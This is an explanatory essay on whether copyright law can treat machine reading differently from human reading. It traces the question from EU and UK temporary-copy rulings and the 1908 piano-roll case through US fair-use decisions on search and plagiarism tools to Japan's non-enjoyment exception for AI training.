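# Whether legal distinctions between machine and human consumption of content can hold

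## What does it mean to treat machine reading and human reading differently?

Copyright gives authors control over certain uses of their works, chiefly copying them and supplying them to the public, but not over reading them. Anyone may read an article or listen to a song without asking the author. Even reading a pirated book is not infringement, though printing it is. A computer, however, has to copy a text before it can do anything with it, and copying needs permission. So a student who reads a thousand newspaper articles and counts how often they mention inflation does nothing that copyright restricts, but a student who has a program do the same job makes a thousand copies.

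Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text or data to find patterns, trends, correlations or other information. Japan, the EU, the UK and Singapore have copyright exceptions that allow it, and American judges address similar questions under the fair use doctrine. The exceptions are based on the idea that a machine analysing a work does something different from a person enjoying it. Generative AI models make that distinction harder to maintain, because they analyse works and then produce text, images and music that people consume.

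### The rights, and what they leave free

Two exclusive rights matter most here. The reproduction right covers copying all or part of a work, by any means and in any form, whether "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent", under Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive (the InfoSoc Directive). The right of making available covers putting a work where members of the public can reach it from a place and at a time they choose, such as by posting a song on a website.

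Both are in dispute in the first generative-AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, brought the case against Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court his opinion in November 2026. An Advocate General's opinion comes before the judges decide and does not bind them.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts and ideas, not the facts and ideas themselves. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar applied the same rule to the separate right that EU law gives to press publishers. In his view, this right protects the form of a publication and gives nobody a monopoly on the news itself. That rule does not stop a chatbot from relaying the facts in an article.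 Problems arise when its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original.

Copyright does not protect the facts that a text and data mining (TDM) program looks for, such as word counts or correlations. It applies to the mining only because the program copies works along the way.

### Reading on paper, by scanner and on a screen

Judges faced this question long before chatbots were common. In 2005 the Danish newspaper publishers' association discovered that Infopaq, a company that wrote summaries of press articles for its clients, was scanning newspapers without permission. Software turned the page images into text, searched the text for a client's keywords, saved each keyword with the five words on either side, and deleted the rest. The summary writer then received a printed cover sheet with those eleven words and their position in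 the text. Both sides accepted that a person could do the same job by hand without anyone's consent, by reading every paper, choosing articles by the same keywords and writing out the same cover sheet.

In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that copyright does not protect individual words. An author creates something by choosing and arranging them, and eleven consecutive words can be a partial copy if they express that creation. The company therefore needed an exception, and relied on Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, which allows some temporary copies. The court read five conditions into it: the copy must be temporary, be transient or incidental, be an integral and essential part of a technological process, have the sole purpose of transmitting a work through a network or enabling a lawful use, and have no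 independent economic significance.

Infopaq lost because of the printout. Paper lasts until somebody throws it away, so the eleven words on the cover sheet were not transient. The scans and text files might have counted as transient if the software had deleted them automatically. In its second ruling, *Infopaq v DDF* (2012), the Court of Justice explained that temporary copies meet the economic condition if they bring no profit beyond that from the lawful use and do not alter the work. Saving time on a lawful task does not count against the copier.

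The converse question, about people who read through a machine, arose with another press-monitoring company, Meltwater. Meltwater had a licence, but the British newspapers' licensing body argued that Meltwater's customers needed one too, even if they only looked at their reports on its website, because their computers made one copy on the screen and another in the browser's store of recently visited pages (the cache). Two English courts agreed.

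In *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited*, Lord Sumption (2013) wrote for the UK Supreme Court that merely reading an infringing article on paper had never been an infringement in English or EU law, and that Article 5(1) treats reading on a screen the same way. The opposite rule would have made infringers of millions of people who come across such an article while browsing. Sumption preferred that publishers collect one large fee from whoever puts the material online rather than tiny sums from each viewer. The drafting history supports his reading, since an EU advisory committee had proposed outlawing any unauthorised reproduction that in effect amounts to consuming the work, and the legislature did not adopt the proposal.

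The UK Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the copies made on screen and in the cache when someone views a website need authorisation, because the question affected the whole EU. In *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd and Others* (2014), the EU court held that they do not. In 2017, in a case about a media player sold with links to pirate streams, it held that this exception for temporary copies does not cover viewers who knowingly stream from unlicensed sources.

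The temporary-copies exception lets people read on a screen about as freely as they read a newspaper, but it offers much less to companies that build AI models. Like Infopaq's printout, a collection of texts that stays on a server until an engineer chooses to delete it is not transient. This is one reason the argument has moved to exceptions written for text and data mining.

### Two general tests

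The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, limits such exceptions through its three-step test. Exceptions to the reproduction right must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The InfoSoc Directive repeats the test for the EU, but how much the test restricts varies. In the second Infopaq ruling, the judges held that a copy meeting all the conditions for temporary copies also passes the three-step test. Sumption reasoned that the legislature had already settled which exploitation is normal and which prejudice is reasonable when it drafted the exception. The test then serves only to keep judges from reading the exception more widely than its purpose requires.

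American law instead has an open-ended defence called fair use. Under section 107 of the US Copyright Act, a judge weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. No single factor is decisive, and courts decide case by case, usually after the copying has happened.

### Four places to draw a line

A lawmaker or judge who wants to treat machines and people differently can look at four things:

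1. the reader: who or what takes the work in, a person or a program;
2. the purpose: what the reading is for, such as enjoyment, research or building a product;
3. the technique: how the reading works, including whether it makes copies, in what form and for how long;
4. the result: what reaches a human being at the end, which may be nothing, a statistic, eleven words or a whole article.

The law can treat the same act differently depending on whether it looks at technique, purpose or result. An Infopaq clerk reading a newspaper and the Infopaq scanner had the same purpose and produced the same cover sheet, so a law concerned only with purpose or result would have treated them alike. The 2009 ruling was based on technique, particularly how long a copy lasts. Copyright also starts from technique, since Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers reproduction without mentioning people or machines.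 Machines fall under it more often because they cannot read without copying. Japan, by contrast, based its exception on purpose.

### From web page to answer

With a generative system the choice is harder, because a work passes through several stages and changes form as it goes.

In the first stage, collection, a crawler (a program that visits web pages one after another) downloads what it finds. The developer then cleans and formats the downloads and stores them as a dataset. These copies are still ordinary files that a person could open and read.

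The next step is training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts its training examples better. For a language model, software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to its internal numbers to reduce the error. Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) that this process usually counts as reproduction, because a computer must copy a text, at least briefly, to split it up.

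Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. They do not store texts as a hard drive does, but a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data exactly or almost exactly. This is called memorisation, and lawyers disagree about whether it makes the weights a copy.

Output, the text or image that the model generates for a user, is the first stage at which a member of the public receives anything. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a 2025 article on the Like Company case, therefore links training to the reproduction right and the release of outputs to the right of communication to the public, which includes the right of making available.

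Many chatbots add retrieval, also called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents, often from the live web, and uses them to write its answer. Retrieval happens after training and raises separate legal questions. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) analyses training, the trained model, the copies made during retrieval and the answer to the user under separate headings.

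In the four-part scheme, a machine reads the content during collection and training, with no immediate result for any person. A machine also reads the content during retrieval, but a person may read the result seconds later. A rule that fits training may therefore not fit retrieval, even when the same company uses the same article.

### The piano roll

American law once distinguished between what a human being could read and what only a machine could. Around 1900 the player piano became a craze. It played from perforated paper rolls, and air passing through the holes worked the devices that sounded the notes. In 1902, 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos were in use in the United States, and manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls. To make a roll, an arranger could use the sheet music to mark on paper where each hole should go. A cutter then punched the holes, and the punched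 paper was the pattern for a master, from which a machine made copies.

White-Smith, a Boston music publisher, owned the copyright in two songs by Adam Geibel, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The Apollo Company sold piano rolls of both without paying White-Smith. Cronin's *Musical Works in Dispute* recounts that White-Smith feared for its sheet-music sales and sued. It argued that copyright protected the composer's conception however it reached the listener, since music is meant for the ear as writing is for the eye. Apollo replied that the statute protected only the tangible printed sheet.

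In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court held that Apollo's player-piano rolls were not copies of the publisher's sheet music. Justice William Day, writing for the Court, defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most of the testimony was that even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music, so Day treated the rolls as parts of a machine. The statute supported his reading, since it required publishers to deposit copies and print a notice on a visible part of them, and it fined infringers by the sheet. Day also worried that the publisher's theory would cover music boxes and phonograph records, which had existed for years without Congress objecting. He conceded that roll makers were using music they had not paid for, but left the remedy to Congress.

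*Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908), in The Talking Machine World, described the ruling as of great importance to the magazine's readers in the record trade.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred out of deference to the earlier cases, but disliked the result. He argued that a composer invents a particular arrangement of sounds, and that protection should extend as far as that arrangement can be reproduced. Anything that mechanically reproduces it should count as a copy, and if the statute was too narrow for that, Congress should change it. Day had considered the technique and whether a human could read the object it produced, while Holmes considered the tune that came out of the piano. From a listener's point of view, Holmes plainly had the better argument, because the roll delivered exactly what the composer had to sell.

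The following year, Congress passed the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers a right over mechanical reproductions of their music. Under a compulsory licence, once a composer had allowed one recording, others could make their own for a fixed royalty. The Act settled payment for rolls and records, but Day's idea of a "copy" remained in place until the Copyright Act of 1976, which defines copies as objects from which people can perceive or reproduce a work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". In its report on the 1976 bill, the House committee named White-Smith as a source of the artificial distinctions that the new wording was meant to end.

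Under the definition in the 1976 Copyright Act, a file on a disk is a copy even though nobody can read it with the naked eye, and so is each download in a training dataset. People can't read a model's weights any more than they can read the holes in a piano roll, but that alone no longer puts an object outside American copyright. Whether a work can be recovered from the weights is a separate and harder question.

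## Why was machine analysis thought harmless to authors?

Once American law counted every computer file as a copy, nobody could defend a search engine the way Apollo had defended its piano rolls, by arguing that it made no copies. The defence had to be that some copies cost authors nothing. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Copyright gives authors control over the communication of their original expression to other people.
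2. A program that analyses a work communicates none of that expression to anyone.
3. Copying a work only in order to analyse it therefore takes nothing that the author is owed.

The claim about copyright's purpose has good support in case law. American courts consider how a work strikes an audience when deciding whether it infringes another. Judge Learned Hand, comparing two fabric designs in 1960, asked whether an ordinary observer would "regard their aesthetic appeal as the same". Courts disregard similarities in the unoriginal parts, even if those parts are why the work sells. In *Copyright for Literate Robots*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2015) concludes from rules like these that copyright is about people engaging with another person's expression.

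The wording of the statutes supports this argument less well, because the reproduction right covers copies whether or not anyone looks at them. The argument therefore relies on the purpose of copyright over its text, and a judge who accepts it needs a legal basis, which American judges had in fair use.

### Copies that nobody reads

An early example is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without paying for a licence, so it copied the code of three Sega games and studied how they communicated with the console. Its own games contained only tiny excerpts of Sega's code and did not pass Sega's expression on to customers. A federal appeals court held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the code's ideas and functional elements, which copyright does not protect.

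Matthew Sag, an American law professor, named this pattern "non-expressive use" in *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009). He was writing about technologies such as search engines, which automatically copy works in bulk as raw material for algorithms and indexes. He argued that copying should not generally count as infringement if it does not communicate the author's original expression to the public. Dave Hansen, writing for Authors Alliance in *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses* (2024), describes such uses as copying that does not offer the expressive side of a work "to be read or otherwise enjoyed". The term describes the use rather than the work, so counting the commas in a highly expressive novel is a non-expressive use.

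Lawyers disagree about whether this is a defence or means that the work was never used. The legal theorist Abraham Drassinower, whom Grimmelmann quotes, argues that treating a text as "a mere pattern of ink" is not a use of the work. On his view, a defendant would not need to rely on fair use, which requires persuading a judge on four factors.

### Free enjoyment

German lawyers have a similar idea in *freier Werkgenuss* (free enjoyment of a work), the principle that people may read, listen and watch without permission. Authors earn their money from those who print, sell or perform the work for other people to enjoy. The article *Text and data mining exceptions in the development of generative AI models* (2024) compares this principle with Japan's non-enjoyment test, which put a similar idea into a statute, and recommends that EU countries build a flexible exception on the German principle.

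Under both the German and the American idea, the purpose of the author's rights depends on people enjoying the work. *Freier Werkgenuss* lets people enjoy a work without the author's permission, while non-expressive use allows copying that leads to no enjoyment. If the law controls copying so that authors can be paid for the enjoyment that follows, they have nothing to be paid for when nobody will ever enjoy the copy. But the German principle protects only the reader, so someone who makes a copy still needs an exception.

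In *Ensuring Text and Data Mining* (2021), the law scholars Rossana Ducato and Alain Strowel try to close that gap by interpretation. Under EU law, a communication infringes only if it reaches a public, but the definition of reproduction mentions no public. Ducato and Strowel propose that a copy should infringe only if somebody uses the work as a work and a public perceives it as one. One of their examples is BlueDot, a system that people used to detect disease outbreaks rather than to read the news. It went through 100,000 news reports a day in 65 languages, compared them with flight records, and warned of the coronavirus outbreak before the World Health Organization did. But they concede that the EU's 2019 copyright directive seems to confirm that mining needs permission or an exception. Their test remains a proposal in Europe, whereas American courts had already decided cases on similar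 reasoning.

### Essays, library books and snippets

Turnitin, a service owned by the company iParadigms, checks school essays for plagiarism. When four high-school students sued over it, about 7,000 institutions subscribed and submitted some 125,000 papers a day. Students who refused to submit got a zero. The software made a "fingerprint" of each paper, compared it with web pages, journal databases and earlier student work, and sent the teacher a report giving the percentage that appeared unoriginal. If the school wished, Turnitin also kept the whole paper to check later ones against it.

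Judge Traxler (2009), writing for a federal appeals court in *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, held that Turnitin's archive of student papers was fair use. The students had argued that Turnitin merely stored their work whole and added nothing. Traxler answered that a use can be transformative, which in American law means that it has a new purpose or character, even if the copier changes nothing. Detecting plagiarism was "completely unrelated to expressive content", and no iParadigms employee had read the papers. The students had also alleged that Turnitin might send a full copy of a paper to any client who asked for one, but they had no evidence that this had happened to their own papers, so the court considered only the archiving. The case would have been much harder for iParadigms if a stranger had received one of the essays.

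The next case, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), was far larger in scale. Universities that had let Google scan their library books pooled the files in a shared digital library called HathiTrust, which by 2014 had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works. It kept four complete copies of the collection, two on servers and two on backup tapes. According to the ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, members of the public who searched for a word saw the page numbers where it occurred and the number of times it occurred on each page. They saw no text unless the copyright owner had allowed it.

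The court allowed HathiTrust's search tool because it showed users none of the books' text. Authors Alliance's *HathiTrust Wins Big Victory for Authors in Authors Guild Case* (2014) quotes the court as finding that copying entire books was "reasonably necessary" to make them searchable, and reports its view that searching posed no risk to any traditional market for them. The law firm Weil (2014) noted that the search tool put no new copies into circulation. The authors feared that hackers would steal the files, but the judges thought this speculative. They also allowed HathiTrust to give the full text to people who are blind or otherwise unable to read print. Sag's principle cannot explain this part of the ruling, because those readers did receive the books.

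Google Books is harder to fit, because its users saw text too. By 2015 Google had scanned more than 20 million books without asking the authors. Some uses of the scans were plainly analytical, such as a tool that charts how often people wrote "the United States is" and "the United States are" over the centuries. But a search within a book also showed up to three snippets, each usually an eighth of a page. To limit what users could piece together, Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, and showed the same three snippets when a search was repeated. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all the reader wanted.

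In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), Judge Pierre Leval held that Google's book search was transformative because it gave the public information about the books, and that authors have no exclusive right to supply such information. He also held that showing snippets of the books was lawful, "at least under present conditions". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the judges accepted that Google might cause "some loss of sales", but thought the snippets too "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete" to replace a book. Leval gave less weight to how much Google copied than to how much it made available to the public as a competing substitute.

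That is a looser standard than Sag's. Three lines of a novel are still the novelist's expression, and the court let Google show them because they were too few and too scattered to compete with the book.

The Authors Guild (2015) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether verbatim copying for a "non-expressive purpose" can be transformative if the copier produces no new expression. It argued that the federal appeals courts were split three against three. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016. In *The New Legal Landscape for Text Mining and Machine Learning* (2019), Sag argued that the HathiTrust and Google rulings followed from copyright's most basic principles and would probably remain settled law. They have remained settled for research that counts and compares. American judges have more recently had to decide whether the rulings also cover the training of generative models.

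### The right to mine

Another argument for letting machines read is that if you may read something, you may also have a program read it for you. Its slogan is that the right to read should be the right to mine, and it does not depend on a theory of expression.

In *Limitations to Text and Data Mining and Consumer Empowerment* (Wolters Kluwer), Ducato and Strowel apply the argument to consumer contracts. Hardly anyone reads website terms and conditions, so researchers have built programs that read them for users and point out risky clauses. In 2018 Ducato and Strowel checked 21 sharing-economy platforms and found that 14 had terms that directly or indirectly ruled out mining, so customers could read the contract but could not have a program read it for them. Four platforms expressly prohibited mining, three banned bots, four forbade copying, and three used wording vague enough to exclude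 it. Two of the sites also had a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may fetch, that blocked the pages containing the terms and the privacy policy.

European consumer and data protection law requires companies to present such information legibly and in plain language. Ducato and Strowel argue that this requirement should include "machine legibility", meaning that the consumer's software must also be able to read the text. They compare such software to a "bionic eye".

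Contract terms are the easy case, since companies are supposed to want their customers to read them and nobody sells access to them. Novels and scientific journals are harder. Publishers set subscription prices with human readers in mind, and Ducato and Strowel note that some already sell mining as an extra service. A right to mine would end those sales, and the two scholars themselves expect that publishers could respond by raising subscription prices for everyone. The argument also depends on the machine being the tool of a particular reader who is already entitled to the text, which fits a scholar with a library card much better than a company that crawls the whole web.

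### A rule that favours robots

The same American cases made Grimmelmann uneasy. On his blog, The Laboratorium (2015), he reduced them to a rule no judge had stated: "copying doesn't count when it's done by robots".

Grimmelmann objects to the incentives this rule creates. A scholar can run a program over a million books for free but must pay full price to read a few of them closely. Copyright is supposed to value a reader's engagement with a work, yet the rule makes engagement the use that people must pay for. Businesses therefore have a reason to use machines for their reading and, since courts are impressed by feats no human could manage, to copy more. The rule also applies regardless of what the machines are for. Spammers' programs recycle Shakespeare and sports stories to get past spam filters, and on this reasoning their copying is as lawful as a historian's. Grimmelmann tentatively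 asked who had thought it wise to give AI researchers free rein over "humanity's complete creative output".

Two news-monitoring cases illustrate the problem. Meltwater, whose British customers had won the right to read its reports on screen, collected articles from 162,000 websites and alerted its American clients to stories on their chosen topics. TVEyes did the same for 1,400 television and radio stations. In 2013 a judge ruled against Meltwater, treating it as a service for human readers. The judge in the TVEyes case found fair use in 2014, on the view that a machine was doing what no person could do. Grimmelmann considered the facts of the two cases "uncomfortably close".

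Grimmelmann called the results of the earlier cases "impeccably correct" as a matter of doctrine. There are also good replies to the warning. A close reader gets the book, while the program gets only word counts. Human copyists have also won on similar grounds. Accolade's engineers did, and courts have generally treated it as fair use when lawyers photocopy scientific articles to file with patent applications. Grimmelmann's answer is that judges reach such results by describing the people as if they were not really readers. One court, for example, called a law firm's use of the articles "indifferent to" the way they were written.

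Scale has not been a reliable defence either. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against the part of TVEyes that let clients watch clips of up to ten minutes, and the human viewers were the deciding factor. In *Fair Learning*, the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey observed that a person who copied as many songs as MuseNet, a music-generating program, would face serious consequences, while robots have traditionally had broad latitude. Ducato and Strowel report that Lemley and Casey also warned that judges might not give machine learning the same latitude, because such systems use entire databases for commercial purposes and rarely transform them.

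These replies address the objection about unfairness better than the one about incentives. A firm that needs the information in a thousand articles still saves money if software extracts it and no employee opens the articles, and it saves more as the software improves.

The replies also depend on the same premise as the theory they defend, that the machine's output contains nothing expressive. Even the right to mine assumes this, since someone whose program passes the text on to strangers is no longer just reading it. In the cases from Turnitin to Google Books, judges could check the premise by looking at the output, which was a percentage, a list of page numbers or a few lines of text. Sag's web page *Non-Expressive Use* lists machine learning alongside search and plagiarism detection. But people use generative models to get sentences, pictures and songs, so for these systems the premise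 needs proof.

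## How does Japan separate analysis from enjoyment?

Japan's Copyright Act separates analysis from enjoyment by the purpose of the use, on the idea that machine analysis does not harm authors. Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work without permission if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, or to let somebody else enjoy them. Companies as well as universities can rely on this exception for "non-enjoyment" uses, and rightholders cannot opt out. The copyright scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno, in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, calls the country a "Paradise for Machine learning".

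### Why Japan changed the law twice

According to *Basic Approach to Provisions for Flexible Limitations on Rights* (2019), from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright, computers were routinely copying works as they processed information by 2009. Authors' rights formally covered these copies, although the copying did authors no real harm. That year the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed several exceptions to allow such copying. One of them, the old Article 47-7, let people copy works for computerised analysis, and Ueno describes it as the world's first text and data mining exception. It covered recording and adapting works but not passing the copies on, and it excluded databases compiled for analysts.

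Each of these exceptions named a particular act, so a harmless new use could infringe merely because it did not fit the wording. Businesses asked for a defence like American fair use. In 2012 the Diet instead added further specific exceptions, including one for testing new technology, but the requests continued. The government called for examples in July 2015 and received 112 (Maeda, 2019, *On the Flexible Limitations on Rights*).

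The government's advisory council considered a fair use clause and rejected it, expecting it to encourage unfair uses and do little for fair ones. According to the Agency, most Japanese companies are careful to obey the law and reluctant to go to court, so they prefer clear rules to flexible ones. The Agency also says that the public does not understand copyright well, so a vague defence might encourage careless infringement. It adds that Japan has no statutory damages, and that rightholders who sue often spend more than they recover.

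In 2017 the council instead proposed sorting uses by how much they could hurt authors. Uses that normally do no harm would get a very flexible exception, and uses that do slight harm would get a somewhat tighter one. The 2018 amendment, in force since January 2019, created Article 30-4 for harmless uses and Article 47-5 for slightly harmful ones.

### Article 30-4, clause by clause

The Agency uses a dictionary definition of "enjoy": receiving and savouring something of spiritual or material value. An act has a purpose of enjoyment if it aims to satisfy somebody's intellectual or emotional wants by having them read, watch or listen to the work. As with the German principle of free enjoyment, an act with a different aim does not deprive authors of a chance to be paid. In *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, Ueno notes that this approach resembles European theories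 similar to Ducato and Strowel's.

To decide whether a use is for enjoyment, the Agency looks at its manner and history as well as at what the user claims. A printer manufacturer may copy paintings to test its machines, a papermaker may copy them to develop a traditional paper suited to reproductions, and a linguist may copy texts to trace how people have spelled a word. But somebody who invites a large audience to a film has a purpose of enjoyment, even if they call the screening a test of moving cinematic techniques.

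The government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), lists three typical cases in the article: testing technology, data analysis, and computer processing in which no person perceives the work's expression. Data analysis means "extraction, comparison, classification, or other statistical analysis" of the language, sounds or images in a large number of works or a large volume of other data. The 2019 guidance already counted collecting data for AI training, and supplying that data to another developer, as non-enjoyment uses.

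People may use the work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary". "In any way" covers more than copying. A law firm's chapter in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) applies it to annotating works and to giving datasets to third parties. The necessity limit has attracted much less discussion. On a plain reading, a developer who needs only a film's subtitles is not allowed to copy the pictures too.

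Article 49 applies when somebody copies a work under the exception and later uses the copy for another purpose. If a person copies films for a training set and then screens them for an audience, the law treats that person as having reproduced the films without the exception.

Finally, under the article's proviso, the exception does not apply if the use "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. This wording resembles the last part of the Berne Convention's three-step test. Article 30-4 does not require lawful access, so almost all the protection it leaves to authors comes from the enjoyment test and the proviso.

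### Showing people a little of the work

Some services analyse works and then show users small parts of them. A plagiarism checker, for example, is more useful if it displays the matching sentences, and Ueno reports that Japanese commentary accepts this under Article 47-5. The same goes for a medical service that analyses case reports, recommends a treatment and shows passages that support it.

Article 47-5 permits by statute roughly what Judge Leval had allowed Google Books to do. It applies to services that use computers to create new knowledge or information, chiefly by searching for where information is or by analysing data and supplying the results. These services may show part of a work if the display is incidental to the service and "minor", which depends on the proportion and amount shown and how precisely it is reproduced. The work must already be public, and the operator must follow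 standards set by the Cabinet. Operators may also copy works in advance to provide the service.

Articles 47-5 and 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act differ on piracy. An operator who knows that a work appeared online illegally cannot rely on Article 47-5 to show even two lines of it. Article 30-4 has no such rule, so a developer may be able to copy the whole work from the same pirate site for training.

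### Purposes that coexist

Lawmakers knew in 2018 that computers could generate pictures and text, but few people used such systems. By 2023 illustrators, performers and developers wanted to know how the law applied to them. The government did not want to wait for court precedents to accumulate, according to *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, by the Agency's copyright division (the Japan Copyright Office). The expert Legal Subcommittee met seven times and received 24,938 public comments. In March 2024 it published guidance, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright*, which does not bind the courts.

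The subcommittee thought that one act can have several purposes, and that Article 30-4 does not apply if any of them is enjoyment. For example, SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law centre, has asked whether playing a song to teach it in a music lesson counts as enjoying it, since the pupils hear the song as well as the technique.

A picture generator can qualify under this rule even though people use it for pleasure. The subcommittee explained in a footnote that Article 30-4 concerns enjoyment of the copied work, not of other works. A developer may therefore want people to enjoy the pictures a model generates, provided that the developer does not aim to reproduce the expression of the pictures used in training.

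The exception covers most ordinary training. It does not apply when a developer gives a finished model more training in order to make it output expression from the training works. Oh-Ebashi, a Japanese law firm, gives the example of a developer that trains a model on many pictures of Mickey Mouse so that it will draw only characters like Mickey. The developer is analysing data, but also aims to reproduce the character's essential features for people to enjoy.

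According to Ueno, the subcommittee thought that additional training on a small number of works could fail the test even without such a deliberate aim. One such technique, LoRA, adjusts a model with a small dataset that then strongly influences its output.

The law is less clear on retrieval. Copyright Agency's *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024) summarises an official English overview that lists collecting works for retrieval-augmented generation among the uses that fail the enjoyment test, but the lawyers in Chambers consider that such copying generally falls within Article 30-4. Whether it does probably depends on whether the system is meant to relay an article's wording or only the facts in it. Ueno explains that where Article 30-4 does not apply, the operator may still be able to rely on Article 47-5 if what it shows is minor and incidental.

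### Can data analysis ever involve enjoyment?

Some Japanese lawyers reject the idea that machine learning can have a purpose of enjoyment alongside one of analysis. The lawyer Matsushita (2025), in *On the Application of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning*, argues that machine learning cannot have the purpose of enjoying works because no human perceives them during the process. On this view, even training intended to reproduce expression counts as data analysis if it meets the statutory definition, and rightholders lose little because they can still sue over infringing output.

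The wording gives this argument some support, because Article 30-4 applies in the listed cases "or in any other case" without a purpose of enjoyment, which suggests that data analysis qualifies automatically. But the Act also mentions data analysis in Article 47-5, which covers services that show people parts of the works. Ueno therefore finds it understandable that the subcommittee applied that article, with its tighter limits, to developers who plan to output the works. Matsushita's argument from perception also seems to read the statute too narrowly, since the statute covers causing "another person" to enjoy a work. A developer who trains a model to draw Mickey Mouse intends other people to enjoy the character, even if nobody looks at the training pictures.

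Other lawyers accept that all training is data analysis but would stop the Mickey Mouse developer through the proviso. Oh-Ebashi observes that this leads to the same result. The choice of route could still affect a lawsuit because, according to Chambers, the defendant pleads the non-enjoyment purpose and the claimant then answers with the proviso. A rightholder who has to rely on the proviso must make the case for unreasonable prejudice.

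### Databases already on sale for analysis

The least disputed use of the proviso concerns databases sold ready for analysis. Copying one for that purpose without paying deprives its owner of a sale. The 2009 law had already excluded such databases.

Ueno describes how the subcommittee applied this to news websites. Some publishers post articles for people to read and also sell an API that lets programs fetch the same material arranged for analysis. A developer who copies a corresponding set of articles from the web pages instead of paying for the API may lose the exception. A developer may also lose it by getting around a site's block on AI crawlers and collecting its articles in bulk, if the site's past licensing suggests that it plans to sell such a database. A robots.txt file alone does not remove the exception.

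This protects much less than it appears to. Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee, stresses that the developer infringes only the copyright in the database, which covers the creative selection or arrangement of its contents. There is infringement only if the scraped articles reproduce that creative selection, and the articles' authors gain no claim of their own. In a July 2024 checklist, the government advised rightholders that they could prevent unauthorised training by having collections of their works sold as training databases. Ueno considered this advice misleading because such sales would not let them stop the use of the works themselves.

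In practice, the proviso gives a partial opt-out to those with enough material to build and sell a database. A large newspaper may manage that, but an illustrator with a personal website could hardly do so.

The subcommittee left open how far the proviso goes beyond such databases, and lawyers disagree about it. Ueno argues that the 2018 amendment aimed to widen the exception, so copying that was lawful under the old Article 47-7 should generally remain lawful. Oh-Ebashi suggests that courts could borrow the American fair use factors to decide what is unreasonable, but that would bring back much of the uncertainty the council tried to avoid.

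### Training on one artist's style

Suppose a developer trains a model only on Studio Ghibli's films or Akira Toriyama's manga. The model then produces thousands of pictures in the same style, but none copies the protected expression of any drawing. Copyright does not cover style, so the pictures do not infringe. The training might still infringe if so many imitations unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

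Most of the subcommittee thought it would not, but several members thought it might, because the interests the proviso protects need not be the same as the harm infringement causes. Ueno reports that after repeated redrafting, this became the only passage where the subcommittee put a minority opinion in the main text rather than in a footnote.

Ueno sides with the majority. Copyright does not protect an artist from competition in the same style, so it is hard to say that the loss from such competition unreasonably prejudices a copyright owner. Reverse engineering like Accolade's is an undisputed example of non-enjoyment use in Japan, and it would be odd if a rival's lost sales made it unlawful. Ueno also worries that the minority's reading would discourage people from building specialised models.

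The minority can reply that the proviso would add very little if it protected nothing more than the right to stop infringing output. One answer, from Matsushita, is that it protects only what owners earn from non-enjoyment uses, such as selling data for analysis. This reading explains why the proviso covers databases but not style, and it fits the statute better than the minority's.

But the majority's position weakens the justification for Article 30-4. The Agency defended the exception by arguing that non-enjoyment uses do not reduce authors' chances of being paid. An illustrator whose clients switch to a model trained on her work has lost those chances, even though none of the model's pictures infringes her copyright.

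### Courts, contracts and the 2026 code

As of September 2026, when Chambers updated its survey, no Japanese court had decided whether Article 30-4 covers training a generative model. The newspapers' pending suits over AI search answers are expected to be the first cases to test the proviso.

The AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not settle the matter either. It sets up a government headquarters and requires a national plan for AI, but has no rules on intellectual property and no penalties. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office added a voluntary code, the Principles-Code, for companies that develop generative AI or offer it to the public. Companies that accept the code disclose information about their training data and crawlers, and explain any departures from its principles. The measures it covers include respecting paywalls and obeying robots.txt, neither of which Article 30-4 requires.

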